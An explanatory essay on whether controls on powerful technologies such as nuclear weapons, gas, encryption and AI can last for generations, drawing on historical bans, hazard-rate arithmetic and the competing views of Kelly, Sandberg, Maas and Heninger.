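# Whether controls on a powerful technology can last indefinitely, and whether many technologies can be controlled at once

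## What it means for a control on a technology to last

Governments have restricted dangerous technologies for centuries. In 1675 France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed not to use poisoned bullets for the rest of the war they were fighting. Under a treaty that took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Some people now propose to halt or slow the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). All of these are controls, meaning rules, together with their enforcement, that ban, delay or restrict the development, possession or use of a technology.

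Can a control on a powerful technology stay effective for generations? And can governments control every dangerous technology, including those nobody has invented yet?

Showing that controls on one technology can last indefinitely would not show that many technologies can be controlled at once. A world that kept nuclear weapons under perfect control for five hundred years could still suffer a catastrophe from an engineered virus. A control may also work for reasons specific to the technology. Nuclear weapons need rare materials that only large and costly plants can refine. In *Differential Technology Development*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg calls this luck, because nobody knew in advance that a chain reaction would not work with household ingredients. Success in controlling nuclear weapons is therefore weak evidence about technologies that do not need such materials.

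### Kinds of control

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) surveys attempts from ancient India to the present to restrain weapons, and sorts them by the stage at which they act. Some deny access to the underlying technology, some forbid production, some cap numbers, and some restrict only what armies do in war. When judging how long a control lasted, it also matters whether the parties planned for it to end.

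A moratorium is a halt meant to end on a set date or when a condition is met. In 1899, at a peace conference in The Hague, states agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons for five years. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* gives 4 September 1905 as the date the agreement ended. China, which ratified late, was a party for less than ten months.

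Relinquishment is a decision not to develop a technology at all, with no planned end. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued for it in a 2000 essay on technologies he thought too dangerous to build. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives the example of "death dust", a radiological weapon that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned.

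Non-proliferation means keeping a technology that some already have from spreading to others. The 1970 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states and forbids its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons.

A limit on using a technology does not restrict possessing it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war, yet Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each entered the Second World War with tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas.

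These kinds of control overlap (the balloon ban was a moratorium on use), but they fail at different speeds. If a state already has the weapons, one order can end a limit on their use within hours. A state that reverses a relinquishment still has to build what it gave up, so other states may have years to notice and respond.

### Survival in law and survival in effect

States renewed the balloon ban in 1907, and the treaty text in the British archive, FCDO (1910), sets its term as "extending to the close of the Third Peace Conference". That conference never met. According to a historical note on the legal database lagen.nu, the declaration is therefore still formally in force, although Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. A German airship bombed Liège about a month after the First World War began, and soon all sides were bombing each other's cities from the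 air. The ban has thus formally remained in force for more than a century after it stopped having any effect.

States also restrain themselves without a binding treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union both held back from neutron bombs without signing an agreement to do so. Members of the Australia Group, founded in 1985, restrict exports that could help others make chemical or biological weapons, though no binding treaty requires it. Scharre and Lamberth conclude from cases like these that the legal status of an agreement has "little to no bearing" on its success. They count a control as successful when it restrains what states do.

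The right test of whether a control lasts is whether it still works, but deciding when it stopped working takes more judgement than looking up the date a treaty lapsed. Scharre and Lamberth rate the chemical weapons ban "generally successful, with some exceptions", and the exceptions include Syria's use of gas against its own people. That rating is fair for a weapon that kills hundreds or thousands at a time. If a technology could kill millions in a single use, one exception would be the failure that the control existed to prevent. How often controls count as having failed therefore depends partly on how much harm the world can absorb.

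### Four ways a control ends

Some controls end because a party breaks them. The Soviet Union was building a second generation of biological weapons when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and it continued the programme into the 1990s. Other parties could not easily have found out, because the convention has no system for checking compliance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites this case to warn that agreements on military AI may give little security without credible verification. A secret breach also makes the historical record misleading, because the control appears intact for years after one party has stopped observing it.

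States sometimes leave a control openly, by withdrawing from it. North Korea is the only state that has ever left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many states that ratified the Geneva Protocol prepared their exit by declaring that it would cease to bind them if an enemy used gas first. A control that expires on its agreed date, however, has not failed on its own terms, though the danger may remain. New START, the treaty that capped the strategic nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in this way recently.

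A control can weaken through gradual neglect without anyone deciding to abandon it. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 bans explosive or inflammable projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Finabel (2026), a European organisation for cooperation between armies, observes that 40mm grenades and .50-calibre multipurpose rounds, both now common, violate the declaration's literal wording. Armies adopted this ammunition without any major renunciation of the declaration beforehand. However, they have mostly avoided bullets meant to explode inside the body, which the ban was intended to prevent, so its purpose has lasted better than its wording.

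The fourth way is to reach the same capability by a new route that the rules do not cover. The Hague conference of 1899 had also banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German soldiers carried 5,730 canisters of chlorine to the front line and opened them by hand. When France and Britain protested, Germany answered that the ban covered only projectiles. Germany had already fired gas shells twice, without effect, which weakens this defence. The British copied the canister method within months, and before long both sides were firing gas shells and no longer pretended to comply.

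Illegal drug makers do something similar when they alter a banned drug just enough to put it outside the law. For AI, a much-discussed rule would apply to any system whose training takes more than a set amount of compute, meaning chips and computing time. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that the threshold would ideally need updating, because better algorithms may reach the same dangerous capability with less compute. A new route can open while every party obeys the rule, whereas breach and withdrawal require a party to defy or renounce it. New routes are therefore a particular problem for controls meant to last through a long period of research.

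### The arithmetic of lasting

Suppose that a control which is still working has a fixed chance h of failing in any given year, by whichever of the four ways. Statisticians call h a hazard rate; failure rate is the plainer name. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times. For small h the result is very close to

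chance of surviving T years = e^(−hT)

where e is about 2.718. A fixed rate is the simplest model in survival analysis, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) remarks in applying it to a different subject. At 1% a year, a control has a 37% chance of lasting a century. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 90%.

If the failure rate is fixed, a control that has lasted eighty years is exactly as likely to fail next year as a new one. Failure is also certain eventually, because e^(−hT) shrinks towards zero as T grows, for any h above zero. In 1985 the cryptographer Martin Hellman made this argument about nuclear deterrence in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War*, comparing it to repeated Russian roulette. He added in a later essay, *Nuclear War*, that with a revolver of 600 chambers instead of six, the player can expect to live a hundred times as long but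 still dies eventually.

The result does not always hold if the probability varies with time, although Hellman claimed that it does. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008), a mathematical paper on what it would take for anything to survive forever, shows that the chance of lasting forever can stay above zero if the yearly risk falls quickly enough. When the risk varies, the sum of all the yearly rates replaces hT in the formula. Failure is certain if that sum grows without limit, but some chance of lasting forever remains if it levels off.

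If a control's failure rate starts at 1% a year and halves every 30 years, the control has about a 65% chance of never failing. *The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula* (2020), a medical statistics paper, uses a rate of this shape to describe groups of patients in which some are permanently cured. It gives the share that never fails as e^(−a/b), where a is the starting rate and b is the speed of decline. Here a is 0.01 and b is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 30, or about 0.023, so a/b is about 0.43. The total risk over all future years is therefore the same as the risk from about 43 years at a constant 1%.

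The table compares this case with three others. In the last row the rate also keeps falling, but more slowly. It is half the starting rate after 30 years, a third after 60 and a quarter after 90.

| Failure rate per year | 30 years | 100 years | 300 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1% | 74% | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% | 0 |
| Fixed at 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 0 |
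| Starts at 1%, halves every 30 years | 81% | 68% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Starts at 1%, falls ever more slowly | 81% | 64% | 49% | 35% | 0 |

A control can last indefinitely only if its failure rate keeps falling towards zero fast enough. Over shorter periods, how high the rate is matters more than whether it is falling. The fixed rate of 0.1% is better than the halving rate for more than four hundred years, so a government planning for one century should prefer it.

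Redundancy, which Eubanks considers, might make a control's failure rate fall over time. If someone keeps data on hard drives that each have an even chance of failing in a year, replaces the failures and adds one more drive every year, the data has a 29% chance of surviving forever. A treaty, export rules and a public taboo might back each other up in the same way, but only if they fail independently, and a war between great powers could end all three at once. If a shared risk like this stays constant, the chance of lasting forever returns to zero. Adding a fixed 0.1% yearly risk to the halving case lowers the chance of surviving a thousand years from 65% to 24%. Failure rates can also rise. Chemical weapons became more shameful over the twentieth century, but aircraft became more useful, and the limits on bombing cities collapsed.

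These rates are illustrations, because nobody has measured the failure rate of a control on a dangerous technology. A record without failures is only limited evidence that the rate is low. Hellman, writing 66 years into the nuclear age, noted how hard it is to estimate the odds of a coin that has only ever come up tails. If the risk of failure were 1% a year, 66 years would pass without a failure about half the time. At 0.1% a year, they would do so 94% of the time. The formula also covers only the time to the first failure. Governments sometimes repair a control after it fails, provided the failure leaves people able to try. Poison gas was in wide use by 1918 but almost absent from the battlefields of the Second World War.

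### Where the four views part

Some writers think controls only postpone a technology. They build on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, according to which people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that is possible, unless research effectively stops. Sandberg finds that none of the bans he reviews "have been watertight" and expects somebody to eventually develop cheap and deadly technologies regardless of the law. On this view, the rate at which controls fail may be low for a while, but it does not keep falling.

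Maas is more hopeful. He lists dozens of weapons and projects that states delayed or dropped, and he argues that people underrate restraint because a technology that nobody built leaves little trace. Bostrom has developed a third position, that lasting safety from every dangerous technology would require both far stronger global governance and policing able to stop nearly any individual or small group before it acts. Supporters of differential technology development want to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. For that purpose, a control that holds for a few decades may be enough.

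People disagree about whether controls fail less often as a taboo becomes established or more often as a technology gets cheaper. They also disagree about whether a handful of governments or everyone with a laboratory has to comply, and whether waiting could bring good defences. The nuclear record, the survival of treaties and the effect of cheaper computing on any pause in AI are relevant to the first question. The number of technologies being controlled matters separately, because the failure rates of independent controls add up.

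## The view that controls only postpone a technology

People who think every control only delays a technology usually start from the technological completion conjecture. Bostrom (2009) states it in *The Future of Humanity* as the claim that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will sooner or later have "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide. The claim is about capabilities rather than particular machines, and it has no deadline.

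Bostrom expects people to reach a capability even if a control blocks the direct route to it. They may get there indirectly, through research that nobody thought to restrict, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected direct route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. He compares research effort to sand poured into a box. Where you pour determines which parts fill first, but the whole box fills if you keep pouring.

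Taken literally, the conjecture looks too strong, because a civilisation with finite resources could never build every possible machine. Sandberg finds this complaint uninteresting. He cares whether somebody, perhaps one person or a small group, could obtain a significant capability if they needed or wanted it. He adds that technological goals have generally become easier to reach, and that more people can reach them. His examples include Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, which Babbage conceived in the 1820s and engineers had mostly built by 1991. On this view, the wait of about 170 years was only a delay. No law caused it, and workshops in Babbage's day could probably have made the parts.

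Sandberg also supports this view with the unilateralist's curse, an argument he developed with Bostrom and Thomas Douglas. Suppose that many well-meaning groups could each build something harmful, and each decides for itself whether to go ahead. If each has a 1% chance of misjudging, the chance that at least one of them builds it is about 10% with ten groups, 63% with a hundred and over 99% with five hundred. As the technology gets cheaper, more groups can build it. However, the argument assumes that the groups cannot coordinate or share information. Controls are supposed to provide that coordination, so the argument does not show that a shared rule would fail.

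Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, take the view furthest. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but cannot keep it from the valley floor. Much of their evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) had already argued from such coincidences that inventions may be inevitable. These cases suggest that stopping a single inventor achieves little, but all four men were free to work and stood to profit, so the cases are a poor guide to what happens when the law forbids the work everywhere.

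Barnett and colleagues write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate whole jobs, so they have an interest in their conclusion. They admit exceptions. Governments could restrict nuclear power, they say, because coal and gas were available instead. Human cloning seems to them a real counterexample, although it has been feasible for only about one generation and would take decades to bring any competitive advantage. They think nobody can forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains. This narrower claim is more plausible but harder to test, because whenever a ban holds, a defender can reply that the gains must have been too small or too slow.

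### Kelly's survey of prohibitions

Kelly also looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the last 1,000 years, to see how bans had fared. He describes the results in his book *What Technology Wants* and in an essay, *The Futility of Prohibition*. He counted official injunctions against a specific technology by a culture, a religious group or a nation, and left out small local bans and technologies that people merely ignored. About 40 cases met his criteria.

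Kelly found that most of these bans lasted little longer than it took accepted technologies of the time to become obsolete. The longest he names are Japan's ban on guns, Ming China's ban on exploration ships, which he puts at three centuries, and a two-century ban on silk spinning in Italy. The guild of French scribes delayed printing in Paris by only 20 years. Kelly concludes that "prohibitions are in effect postponements", and that they have grown shorter because technologies now replace one another faster.

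Kelly's figures record how long a ban stood, which may differ greatly from how long it worked. Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow in 1139. Kelly says this ban lasted 50 years, but he quotes the historian David Bachrach, who judged such bans "not at all effective", and concedes that effectiveness is the harder question. It also seems odd to count a ban as a failure if it lasted until the technology was obsolete. Kelly could answer that the replacement usually offers the same capability, which is Bostrom's point about indirect routes.

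Many of Kelly's examples are also local, as when Florence banned its bankers from using Arabic numerals in 1299 while the rest of Italy adopted them. He infers that a technology banned in one place will thrive in another. That is a fair objection to a ban by one city or country, but a much weaker one to a ban that every capable country has joined.

### How bans have failed

Sandberg's chapter describes several failures with clearer causes. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption because it worried about crime and national security. It classified the software as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device with a back door for the authorities. But encryption consists of algorithms and computer code, which anyone with a copy could send abroad over the internet. Barnett and colleagues say the effort collapsed within five years.

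Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for the ban. The ban protected dairy producers from a competitor, so it depended on their keeping their political influence, yet it lasted 63 years. If a control on a deadly technology lasted as long, it would protect two generations, and many people would call it a success.

A control can slow people who obey the law far more than the people it is most important to stop. Recreational drug offences have perhaps received more legal attention than any other kind of crime. Governments have spent decades trying to reduce both supply and demand, yet production and use remain widespread. Buyers want the drugs badly, and producers can work in small, cheap premises that are hard to monitor. Criminal producers have also kept innovating, for instance with the Siegfried method of making fentanyl. But scientists,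 who work in the open and depend on grants, largely stopped studying the drugs because of the bans.

In these three cases, people already had the technology when governments acted. The failures are good evidence that it is hard to control a technology that exists, that many people want and that is easy to copy or make, but weaker evidence about one that nobody has built yet. A closer test came in 1996, when the United States Congress barred federal money for research that harms or destroys human embryos. Private funders carried on, and individual states later put up money to keep researchers from moving overseas. Research on embryonic stem cells continued in America and elsewhere. However, the control only withheld federal money and did not forbid the work.

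### Why bans appear to be getting shorter

Kelly bases his claim that bans have become shorter on a chart of each ban's length against the year it began. The chart includes only bans that have ended. A ban that began in 1980 could therefore appear in his 2010 book only if it had lasted thirty years or less, while one that began in 1200 could have lasted eight hundred.

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that governments start four bans in each of the years below, and that the four always last 20, 60, 160 and 400 years. The true average is 160 years throughout. Someone who counts only the bans that had ended by 2010 would find this:

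| Year the bans began | Ended by 2010 | Average length of those that ended | Longest that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 4 of 4 | 160 years | 400 years |
| 1500 | 4 of 4 | 160 years | 400 years |
| 1700 | 3 of 4 | 80 years | 160 years |
| 1900 | 2 of 4 | 40 years | 60 years |
| 1980 | 1 of 4 | 20 years | 20 years |

The average falls to an eighth of its starting value, although the bans are no different. Real bans may also have become shorter, but Kelly's chart would slope downwards even if they had not. Incomplete records probably make the slope steeper. A five-year ban in 1200 is less likely to have left any trace than one in 1950, so the medieval bans that historians know about are probably the longer ones.

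A better count would include bans still in force, using the time each has lasted so far. In 2010 the St Petersburg Declaration on exploding bullets was 142 years old and the Geneva Protocol was 85. Both have been violated, but so was the crossbow ban, and a survey that includes it has no reason to exclude them.

The old, long bans at the other end of the chart also have problems. In his book, Kelly says Japan's gun ban lasted three centuries, but in his essay he says one. Sandberg calls the content, length and effect of the Chinese sea bans highly debatable. The bans were meant to suppress piracy and insurgency and were tied to the politics of tributary trade, and successive dynasties changed both the reasons for them and how strictly they applied. Such a shifting policy on trade and coastal security probably does not amount to a three-century ban on a kind of ship.

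Discussions of successful bans also often mention the Ottoman Empire. In the usual story, Sultan Bayezid II forbade Muslims to print in Arabic script in 1485, Selim I confirmed the order in 1515, and it stood until 1727. Sandberg considers the evidence for the ban scant. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* reports that generations of historians relied on a page in a book published in 1584, and that nobody has found an official document. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz 2017) treats the ban as a rumour that began in early modern Europe and that Ottomans took up in the nineteenth century.

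Printing came late to the Ottoman Empire. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin argue in *The political economy of mass printing* (2012) that the state regulated the press heavily because printing would have weakened the religious authorities who gave the ruler legitimacy. Sultan Ahmed III permitted printing in 1727, but according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, it began in earnest in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire only in the following century. Since printing stayed rare for decades after the government allowed it, the law was probably not the only thing holding it back.

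Doubts about these cases weaken some favourite examples of bans that lasted for centuries. They also weaken Kelly's argument, because his downward trend needs some of the same cases as early high points.

### Whether the conjecture assumes its conclusion

The survey is therefore weak support for the idea that controls must fail, and much depends on the conjecture. The conjecture applies only if research does not effectively stop. A sceptic might object that this condition assumes controls will fail to stop research, which is what they are meant to do.

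But Bostrom's condition concerns science and technology as a whole. If governments ended all work on one weapon while physics, chemistry and computing continued, the conjecture would still imply that somebody eventually obtains the capability. Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture would be false if some important capability always remained too difficult to develop, or if people could develop it but never did, which is the goal of permanent relinquishment.

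A better objection is that no observation could show the conjecture to be false. If a ban had held for five centuries, a defender could still call it a delay. A defender could also explain away a capability that never arrived by saying it was not "important" or "basic". Because history cannot settle the claim, its defenders have to rely on their account of how controls are undermined.

That account has some merit, because researchers with no interest in a forbidden field keep producing better instruments and methods, some of which make the forbidden work cheaper. If a project costs $10 billion and general progress halves the cost every ten years, it will cost $1 million after about 133 years. If the cost halves every five years, that takes about 66 years. Falling compute needs raise the same problem for AI. To stop costs from falling this way, governments would have to restrict neighbouring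 fields too, and each added restriction would bring them closer to the general halt that the conjecture excludes. Defenders can therefore argue that lasting control of one technology tends to require control over much else.

The weak point of this view is its assumption that a technology becomes harder to stop as it gets cheaper. General progress also gives inspectors better sensors and computers, and the conjecture does not establish whether hiding a technology or detecting it will get easier faster. Some costs may also stop falling, for instance where a technology needs a scarce material. Bostrom describes a possible future in which a very stable political system with much greater powers of surveillance chooses to preserve the status quo. He thinks such a plateau is less probable over longer periods, but he does not rule it out.

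He also points out that people may obtain a capability and never use it. A limit on use, like the one in the Geneva Protocol, could therefore last even if the conjecture is entirely true.

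## The view that restraint can last for generations

Some writers think people leave promising technologies alone more often than the completion conjecture implies. In their view, scientists, officials and companies can use existing laws and institutions to keep a technology unbuilt or unused for generations. Matthijs Maas makes the broadest case for this in his Verfassungsblog essay.

Several of his examples involve no control at all. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody noticed such a simple improvement. Investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Other technologies were considered and then dropped. The United States gave up nuclear-powered cruise missiles, partly because of the risks and its treaty commitments, although Russia has since tested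 one. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early relative of the internet, and conflicts of interest within the French elite put an end to the country's hovertrains.

Some of these cases are better evidence about controls than others. The flying shuttle shows only that people can be slow to invent things, and the hovertrains' backers lost a political fight. Maas says that concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure led to restraint in a few cases, which are the most relevant here. The sawmills are stronger evidence than they seem, because investors avoided them for centuries for fear of a law that did not exist. That fits Sandberg's observation that businesses often avoid a technology when its legal position is unclear.

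Maas thinks missing records are only one reason observers underrate restraint. People remember new weapons and broken treaties, but when a state declines to build something, they later assume that it could never have worked and that the state would have raced to build it if it could have. This bias is probably real. However, secrecy can hide violations as well as restraint, as it did with Soviet biological weapons. Maas also does not compare his list with the attractive technologies that were developed, so it shows that long restraint is possible but not how common it is.

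His advice for AI is cautious. Past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, offered no profitable product along the way, had a single institution in charge or was unpopular. He finds these features weaker or absent in AI. He still wants governments to have restraint as a backup, and he suggests ways to achieve it other than treaties. Lawyers could try to change how officials perceive a technology, or steer investment towards hardware that suits other approaches. Early funding for a rival approach to AI may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's systems, by decades.

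### When bans succeed

Sandberg is more pessimistic than Maas, but he also looks for what successful bans have in common. He finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or has an obvious use, when few people want it, and when a single body makes and enforces the decisions. In 2006, for example, the United States Congress stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling websites. Some gamblers got around the rule, but it kept an online gambling industry aimed at Americans from growing.

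Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. A cloning laboratory is neither large nor conspicuous, and each country makes its own rules, so two of Sandberg's conditions are not met. He thinks the bans have worked simply because very few people want a clone.

The Chinese researcher He Jiankui used gene editing to make inheritable changes to human genes without state oversight. Sandberg cites him to support the idea that somebody eventually does whatever is possible. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, the researcher Jeffrey Heninger cites the same episode as an example of restraint, because only one man did it and the authorities arrested him. Either reading can be fair, depending on how much harm one exception can do.

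A 1977 convention forbids hostile changes to the environment that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Maas credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War. Sandberg points out that cloud seeding was limited and unreliable, and that nobody has achieved militarily useful weather control since. The convention remains in force, but it has never had to stop armies from using a weapon they badly wanted.

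The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, in force since 1998, is a better test. The International Committee of the Red Cross believed production was imminent, and called the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest that had not yet been used in battle. Interest in such weapons has stayed low, but developers have produced lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment, which may partly circumvent the protocol.

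In all three cases, few people wanted the technology or it barely worked. A sceptic can accept these cases and still expect controls to fail when a technology offers large gains.

### Refusing something valuable

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has tried to answer this objection. Heninger looked for cases where people could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. He studied nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a trial vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease.

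Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that the United States loses $16 billion a year by restricting nuclear power. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. The estimate assumes that, under different regulation, nuclear plants would generate a fifth of this in place of coal plants, for $20 less per megawatt-hour. Saving $20 on each of those 0.8 billion megawatt-hours gives the total.

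The $20 figure is based partly on South Korea, where building a reactor costs about a quarter as much as in the United States. If American nuclear power costs $150 per megawatt-hour and construction accounts for 80% of that, Korean building costs would lower the price to $60. Coal power costs between $70 and $160. Coal also kills about 25 people per million megawatt-hours, mostly through air pollution, compared with 0.03 for nuclear power, so switching from coal to nuclear would save about 20,000 lives a year.

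The result depends heavily on nuclear plants replacing coal. If they replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be marginal and about 2,000 lives would be saved. Coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% in 2010 to 20% in 2022, so in Heninger's calculation nuclear power replaces practically every coal plant in the country. The United States probably gave up more in earlier decades than it does now.

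The cost of Germany's choice is easier to estimate because the country closed reactors that already worked. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, whose figures Heninger uses, estimate that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths from air pollution. They put the benefit from less waste and a lower risk of accidents at about $0.2 billion. Germany still shut its last reactors in April 2023.

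The potential benefit of geoengineering is larger. In a second AI Impacts study titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger estimates that spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet would have a direct cost of $1–10 billion a year and a global benefit of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. However, no single country or company would receive most of that benefit. A large country might gain about $10 billion a year, and a coastal city could protect itself just as cheaply with levees. The benefit is also disputed. In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2024), Tang and Kemp ask whether large-scale solar geoengineering could be more dangerous than climate change.

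A study described in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* estimates that using challenge trials early in the COVID-19 pandemic would have brought vaccines one to eight months sooner and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) puts the possible savings at trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands or millions of lives. Yet researchers ran the first such trial for a COVID-19 vaccine only after regulators had approved several vaccines. The restraint was never complete, since researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials for various diseases between 1970 and 2018. The pandemic shows that an ethical rule can survive extreme pressure for some months, but not that it can last for generations.

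Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, says his biggest doubt about these cases is who would have received the gains. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company cannot sell. An earlier vaccine might not have earned its maker much more money. The cases answer only part of the sceptic's objection. Governments and voters have turned down large benefits, including benefits to their own citizens, but that is weaker evidence that a company or an army would turn down a gain it could keep.

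### How restraint can reinforce itself

Korzekwa thinks social norms deter people more than fines do. If a drug company had infected volunteers in defiance of regulators, it would have lost its standing among doctors and perhaps its business. Regulators also have an incentive to refuse approval, because people blame them for approvals that go badly but give them little credit for those that go well. Nor do people hold them responsible for good things they failed to approve.

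Scientists have particular influence early in a technology's development. Before 2006, a taboo discouraged papers on geoengineering, and only one or two appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, published one, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. A small community can hold back a whole field with little effort, but one respected member can end the restraint.

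Preventing people from using a technology also slows its development. Costs normally fall as producers gain experience, and American reactors followed this pattern until about 1970. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then tightened its safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. With fewer plants, engineers learned less, so nuclear power stayed expensive and fewer people wanted it. Similarly, it takes research to show that geoengineering is safe, but opponents of experiments argue that nobody has shown this yet.

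If this is how restraint works, a control's failure rate can fall as the control ages, as it must for the control to last indefinitely. But regulation only partly explains what happened to nuclear power. Costs also rose, though much more slowly, in France, which embraced nuclear power. Noahpinion's *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* argues that reactors were never able to get much cheaper, while solar power and batteries improved enormously. If so, people accepted the restraint partly because they could get electricity another way, as Barnett and colleagues also suggest.

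Norms also differ between countries. For example, France builds nuclear reactors, but Italy does not allow them. The world can tolerate this difference for reactors because, according to Korzekwa, someone worried about nuclear waste probably thinks two plants are about twice as bad as one. But he warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, in which case controls as successful as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

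### Stopping invention and stopping spread

Heninger argues that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing the spread of something that already exists. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and it depends on educated workers, capital, the rule of law and the prospect of profit. If regulation stops the work in those cities, it usually does not just move to another country. Copying is easier because the designs exist and everyone can see the benefits. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did. Heninger says these vaccines worked less well because the best medical research was still in the West.

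The failed controls on encryption, margarine and drugs fit his claim, but the simultaneous discovery of the aluminium process in America and Europe fits it less well.

Heninger also points out that countries still build reactors to designs from before 1970. China has a small experimental molten-salt reactor based on one that ran at Oak Ridge in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. He takes this as a sign that American regulation slowed reactor research around the world. But the Chinese reactor also shows that one country can resume work that another abandoned half a century earlier. Giving up a technology is probably safest before anyone has built a working example, because anyone who later takes up the work has less to copy.

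A commenter on the forum version of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* objected that AI pays off much faster than nuclear power. A company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so politicians will find it harder to win support for strict rules. Barnett and colleagues make a similar exception for technologies with quick and overwhelming gains. The AI Impacts cases don't show whether this objection is right, because none of them offered a single company or country gains that were both quick and overwhelming.

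### Restraints that are weakening

In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. According to New Atlas' *FAA updates regulations for new supersonic age*, the ban shut the Anglo-French airliner Concorde out of a major market and influenced other countries' rules. Concorde's makers built only 20. Kelly's inference that a technology banned in one place thrives in another fails in this case because the United States was one of the largest markets.

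An executive order of June 2025 directed the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes to let airliners exceed the speed of sound if the pressure of the sonic boom at the ground stays within 0.11 pounds per square foot. The House passed a similar bill in March 2026, and it was still pending in the Senate in June, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). The public had until 17 August to comment on the FAA's proposal (National Law Review, *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights*, 2026). The FAA still has to set noise limits for take-off and landing, and its deadline for final noise standards is June 2027.

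This ban has worked much like a moratorium that ends when engineers solve the problem, rather than when people defy it. The FAA said in 1973 that the ban's purpose was to protect people from booms, and that supersonic flight without a boom at the ground might one day be possible. In February 2025 the company Boom Supersonic demonstrated such a flight, at a speed and altitude where the atmosphere bends the boom back upwards. The proposed rule would still protect people from booms. Commercial rivalry also played a part, since the order's title includes the phrase "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight".

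American policy on nuclear power is changing too. Construction had nearly stopped, though a plant in Georgia had already finished two reactors begun in 2013. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to overhaul its rules and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, criticise this kind of loosening of the rules for undermining nuclear regulation in the service of AI. They defend two principles behind the rules against critics, that any dose of radiation adds some risk and that operators should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Korzekwa, by contrast, thinks the safety regime is badly mistaken. Demand from AI companies may also have strengthened the temptation to build reactors, because a company that needs electricity for its own computers can capture the benefit of a new one.

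Heninger describes opposition to geoengineering at three stages: publishing papers, running outdoor experiments and deploying the technology. Opposition to publishing gave way in 2006, and opposition to outdoor experiments is now under pressure. Opponents stopped a planned experiment in Sweden in 2021 and another in California in 2024 (Marcus, *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*). But a start-up called Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*).

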